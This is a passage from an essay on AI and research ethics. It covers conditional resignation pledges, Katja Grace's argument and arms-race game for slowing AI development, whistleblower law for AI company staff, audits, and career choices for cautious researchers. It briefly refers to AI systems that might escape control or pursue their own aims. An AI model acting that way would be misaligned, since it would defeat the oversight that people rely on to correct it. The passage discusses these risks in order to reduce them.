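The first 20 departures increase the total harm, because the employer fills every post. Further departures leave posts empty, but the total does not fall below its starting level until more than 30 people have left. A worried employee who resigns alone adds half a unit of harm. She could instead promise to leave once 40 people have signed the same pledge. She would then add no harm if the campaign failed, and would help cut the total from 60 to 50 if it succeeded.

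Recruiting the possible replacements to the pledge is even better. If ten of the 20 people in reserve also promise to refuse, the break-even point drops from 30 departures to 15. Bethe's 1995 appeal to weapons scientists also addressed possible replacements.

The threshold is hard to set. In this example, a pledge that took effect at 20 signatures would do the most harm possible, while one that needed all 60 would give every employee a veto. Bostrom and colleagues compare agreements that require unanimity to the Norse myth of Baldr, in which the goddess of the underworld would release him only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

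The organisers would also have to keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, or the employer could get rid of the early signatories. Afterwards the employer would probably raise pay, as buyers of immoral work had to do in the labour-market experiments, and some people would break their promise. New graduates would also arrive, and if three of the less careful kind joined each year, total harm would pass 60 again in the third year. The pledge would therefore only delay the harm, which is useful if somebody uses the time to write rules or make the work safer.

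#### Whether a slowdown is realistic

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that many people who worry about AI had assumed nobody could slow it down and had dismissed trying without much thought. Grace's idea of a slowdown ranged from a fall in general funding to a halt on particular kinds of system until somebody had shown that they were safe.

Her main evidence is that people often hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although she estimates that the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks commercial pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mould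 in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace chose these examples because they were slowdowns, so they show that slowdowns happen but not how often people tried to slow a technology and failed. Few of the technologies had as much money behind them as AI has now. Caution can also cause deaths, as the strep vaccine example shows.

Grace also argues that coordination need not involve a world treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to, and if AI is dangerous enough, good information might be all that restraint requires. Failing that, disapproval could spread until it deterred even people who were not worried themselves, just as almost everyone who thinks Victorian clothes look better still avoids wearing them in the street because it would seem odd. The strength of the disapproval matters for adverse selection, because mild stigma drives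 away mainly the worried, while stigma strong enough to put off everyone reduces the amount of research without changing the mix of researchers as much.

Grace was answering an objection she attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful AI companies and let reckless ones develop the technology first. She replied with a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build a weapon. Building uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, in which each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then added a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units.

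If the chance of destruction is d, building alone is worth 9 − 20d, compared with 0 if neither player builds. So each player does best by building when d is below 45%. If the other player is building anyway, joining in is better whenever d is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, a range that includes the 50% in Grace's own example, each player does best by copying the other. Above 90%, neither should build.

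Grace stressed that her numbers were made up, and the most important of them is the loss from extinction. If each player loses 100 from extinction instead of 10, the first cut-off falls from 45% to about 8%, while the second stays at 90%. Players who mind extinction that much would be willing to hold back over a wide range of risks if each trusted the other to do the same. A conditional pledge suits that situation because nobody gains by breaking it. The game assumes, however, that both players know the risk, and a player who wrongly put it at 2% would still race.

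Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. This guess had a partial test in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed pacing but set no common limit. Grace said she was undecided about whether any particular measure was a good idea, and mainly asked people to consider such measures. She thought even a slowdown of a year or two would help, because public opinion and international politics can change quickly.

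### Making room for dissent

Worried researchers would have less reason to leave if they could object safely and somebody had to listen. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

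That June, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI researchers and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reports. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) adds that three eminent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The letter asked AI companies to make four promises:

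- They would not use agreements that stop people from criticising them over risks.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns.
- They would let staff take criticism to regulators and the public.
- They would not punish anyone who published confidential information about a risk after other routes had failed.

The last promise is the hardest for a company to make, since the employee would decide when the other routes had failed.

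#### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories much, because most such laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and building an AI system that might escape control was not yet illegal.

California became the first large exception when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, explains that any employee can report a breach of the act, such as a misleading safety statement. Staff whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents can also report a danger that breaks no law. The largest developers must give them an anonymous channel, update them monthly on their report, and inform the board every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the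 act with making employers post notices of these rights.

The act has large gaps. A danger counts only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The act leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, though the employee can also sue. The act protects only reports to government or to certain people inside the company, so an employee who took a concern to an independent group such as METR could not rely on it.

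Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, say it would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Twenty-two groups have backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

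It is not yet law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to rush it through the Senate in late September 2026 and that it was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that a July vote to begin Senate debate on the defence bill had failed and that the debate had still not started.

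Even a good whistleblower law would be hard to apply when the reason for a dismissal is disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, she disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. California's act helps a little by shifting the burden of proof onto the employer. It does less to ensure that a report leads to action, since LawAI notes that no state official has clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law. A worried engineer might reasonably decide not to stay in a job just to make protected reports to officials who cannot act on them.

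Protecting dissent also conflicts with the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, because most officials with access would presumably have voted against it. They suggested counting outsiders' views too. A law that protects reports to a public authority is a workable compromise, since it takes the decision away from the employer without letting each employee publish whatever they think best.

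#### The power to say no

The power to stop a project gives a cautious researcher a better reason to stay than the right to complain does. That power depends on other people accepting it. Harvard's geoengineering researchers had agreed to listen to their advisory committee. OpenAI's board had more formal power, but the company's employees could leave.

The number of objections needed to block a project also matters. Suppose five safety officers make errors of the same size as in the voting example. If any one of them could block a project, they would block a good one, with a value of +1, 58% of the time. If it took two objections, they would block it 18% of the time, and they would still stop a bad project, with a value of −1, in more than 99% of cases. Real officers work in the same building and read the same memos, so their errors would overlap and requiring a second objection would make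 less difference.

A company can also create such a job for show. Remmelt Ellen's complaint about safety-washing applies to a safety officer who never stops anything, since she may reassure customers more than she restrains engineers. Grace also doubted the value of being "in the room". She argued that if people switch on superhuman systems that will pursue their own aims regardless, how those people feel hardly matters, though she would still pay a lot to be there and try. Her doubt does not apply to someone who can refuse to switch the system on. A company could show that the job is real by publishing how often the safety officer has delayed a project and how often managers have overruled her.

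### Rules that bind everyone

Rules can narrow the difference in harm between cautious and less cautious researchers. In the earlier break-even example, where a researcher would do 1 unit of harm and her replacement 3, leaving backfires if the chance of replacement is above 33%. If a regulator imposes precautions that cut these figures to 0.9 and 1.2, leaving backfires only above 75%. Strict rules therefore make the work safer and also make it safer for worried researchers to refuse it.

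Biology has the longest history of such measures. American laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and the FBI checks everyone who will handle them. The FBI looks for grounds for exclusion such as a criminal record, so the check would not exclude a law-abiding scientist with sloppy habits. Biosafety committees address the problem more directly. At institutions that take federal money for recombinant DNA research, a committee must consider the containment for each hazardous experiment, whoever proposes it. However, the members usually know the applicants, and a private company that takes no such money can often avoid the process.

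Funders can impose conditions without waiting for a legislature. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, recommends in its ethical framework for climate intervention research that funders have an independent body approve any project with significant risks before it starts, and examine larger or riskier projects more closely. A contributor discusses the framework's limits in Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research*. Make Sunsets and Stardust answer to customers and investors, so a public funder has little influence over them. A respectable framework may also make geoengineering look normal. If only universities comply, the conditions could worsen adverse selection, as the protests may have done.

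#### Audits of AI companies

Before 2025, AI companies had few binding safety duties in the United States. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that provides for outside audits. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a discussion draft that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

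The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, under which independent organisations would review developers' work. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by the end of November Lori Trahan, one of the act's two sponsors, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, the situation in which the character of a company's staff will matter least.

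In September, senators were discussing a broader "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable and considered the measure unlikely to become law. President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in its briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

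Without a licensing law, the government has improvised. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models from public use, then lifted the controls by the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the order. Such an order can stop careless and careful companies alike, but neither can work out in advance what they must do to avoid one.

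Penalties have to be large to change behaviour. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost the AI company $100 million. The draft's maximum penalty of $1 million a day would come to $30 million over thirty days, so a company that cared only about money would skip the month of testing and pay the penalty. Audits are also weaker if the company chooses the auditor or decides what the auditor may see and publish. METR has complained about redactions at OpenAI.

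#### Whether the work moves elsewhere

People often object that strict rules will send dangerous research to places with laxer ones. Bostrom and colleagues saw this problem in their own proposal. If every scientist defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse recurs among nations, and the country that has the most favorable view of the research will allow it.

How much work moves to another country depends on the resources it needs. Make Sunsets needed little more than balloons and sulphur dioxide, so it could carry on abroad more easily than flu researchers could. Training the largest AI models takes huge numbers of scarce chips, so it should be harder to move than Make Sunsets' work, though a company with several data centres abroad could shift some of it. Grace adds that countries with very different cultures have often ended up with similar limits on risky technologies without a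 treaty.

She also argued that regulators can slow a field without understanding it, since it is easier to obstruct something than to run it well. Such regulation can probably reduce the amount of research, but it is a poor way to improve the mix of researchers in the field, because vague or clumsy rules favour the people who are best at getting round them.

### Money, credit and careers

The last way to change who does dangerous work is to offer people better work elsewhere. This can backfire within the dangerous field, because the most reluctant staff will leave first. In the wage model that Schneider and colleagues used, a worker with an aversion of 10 accepted an immoral job at a wage of 35 when her best alternative was worth 20. If a charity offers her safety work worth 25, she will need 40 to stay. A colleague with no aversion who gets the same offer needs only 30, so he stays at the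 old wage.

That can still be a good trade if the outside job does enough good to outweigh the harm her replacement does. The best outside jobs are probably those that affect the companies she left. LawAI says California's agencies will need specialist expertise to judge reports of AI incidents, and few people have that expertise without having worked on such systems. A government that wants to hire former AI researchers as inspectors will have to pay them well, though it need not match a company's salary for people who would prefer the work.

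Public money can also pay for open research that companies would otherwise do in private. Britain's ARIA has done this for climate cooling, though the company Stardust raised most of its money after the programme began. Open research helps everyone, including careless researchers, so funders have to choose what to publish. Test results showing whether a particle damages the ozone layer are safer to publish than a design for an aircraft to spread it.

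Scientists work for credit as well as money, and secrecy deprives them of credit. When Leo Szilard campaigned to withhold fission results, he suggested, according to Grace, giving scientists funding in place of the recognition they lost. Grace proposes a journal that would check hazardous results, announce that they exist without giving details, record who was first, and pay the researchers for taking part. This would weaken one of the main temptations to publish first, but it would do little to deter someone like He Jiankui, who wanted the whole world to know about his work.

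Companies could also pay more in salary and less in deferred shares. An employee whose shares depend on staying, or on keeping quiet after leaving, stands to lose a lot of money by acting on a new worry about the work. With more of their pay in salary, staff would be somewhat less loyal to the company, but those who stayed would be more likely to be there because they thought the work was right.

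### Before joining or refusing

Someone with an offer from a hazardous project cannot wait for Congress or 40 colleagues to act, but she can find out details about the job that the general argument does not cover.

A cautious researcher who is offered a post should first consider who would do the work if she refused. She can ask how long the post has been vacant and how many people reached the last round. If there were several good finalists, refusing will probably make little difference, but if the search has lasted a year, refusing may leave the post empty. The case for joining is strongest when she knows something about the next candidate, as George's older colleague did in Bernard Williams's example, but few applicants do.

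Next she needs to know what the job lets her decide, and she can learn little about that from a title with "safety" in it. She can ask the last person who held the post when they delayed something and whether it stayed delayed. She can also ask what happens if she and the product manager disagree the week before a release. If nobody can think of an example of such a delay, she should assume that her caution will affect her own experiments and not much else. That might be enough in a pathogen laboratory, where one person's habits can cause an accident.

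Before she signs a contract to join a company, she should read the agreement she would sign on leaving. She should check whether she would lose shares by criticising the company, whether she would count as an employee or a contractor, and whether a whistleblower law would cover her role. She also needs enough savings to be able to resign. Like Joe Carlsmith, she could put her views on record before she starts, though she need not publish them. She could write down her estimate of the danger and the events that would make her leave, and give a copy to a friend outside the field. If she later changes her mind, the friend can ask whether the change came from the evidence or from working at the company.

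Her decision also depends on what else she could do with her career. A post that does slightly more good than harm is a bad choice if she could instead inspect such laboratories, or do safety research somewhere that does not also build the technology. It is often hard to compare these options fairly because the company's offer is specific and the alternatives are vague. She could give herself a month to turn one of them into a specific option before she answers.

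These questions concern only consequences. If she believes the work is wrong in itself, she can turn it down without estimating how replaceable she is.
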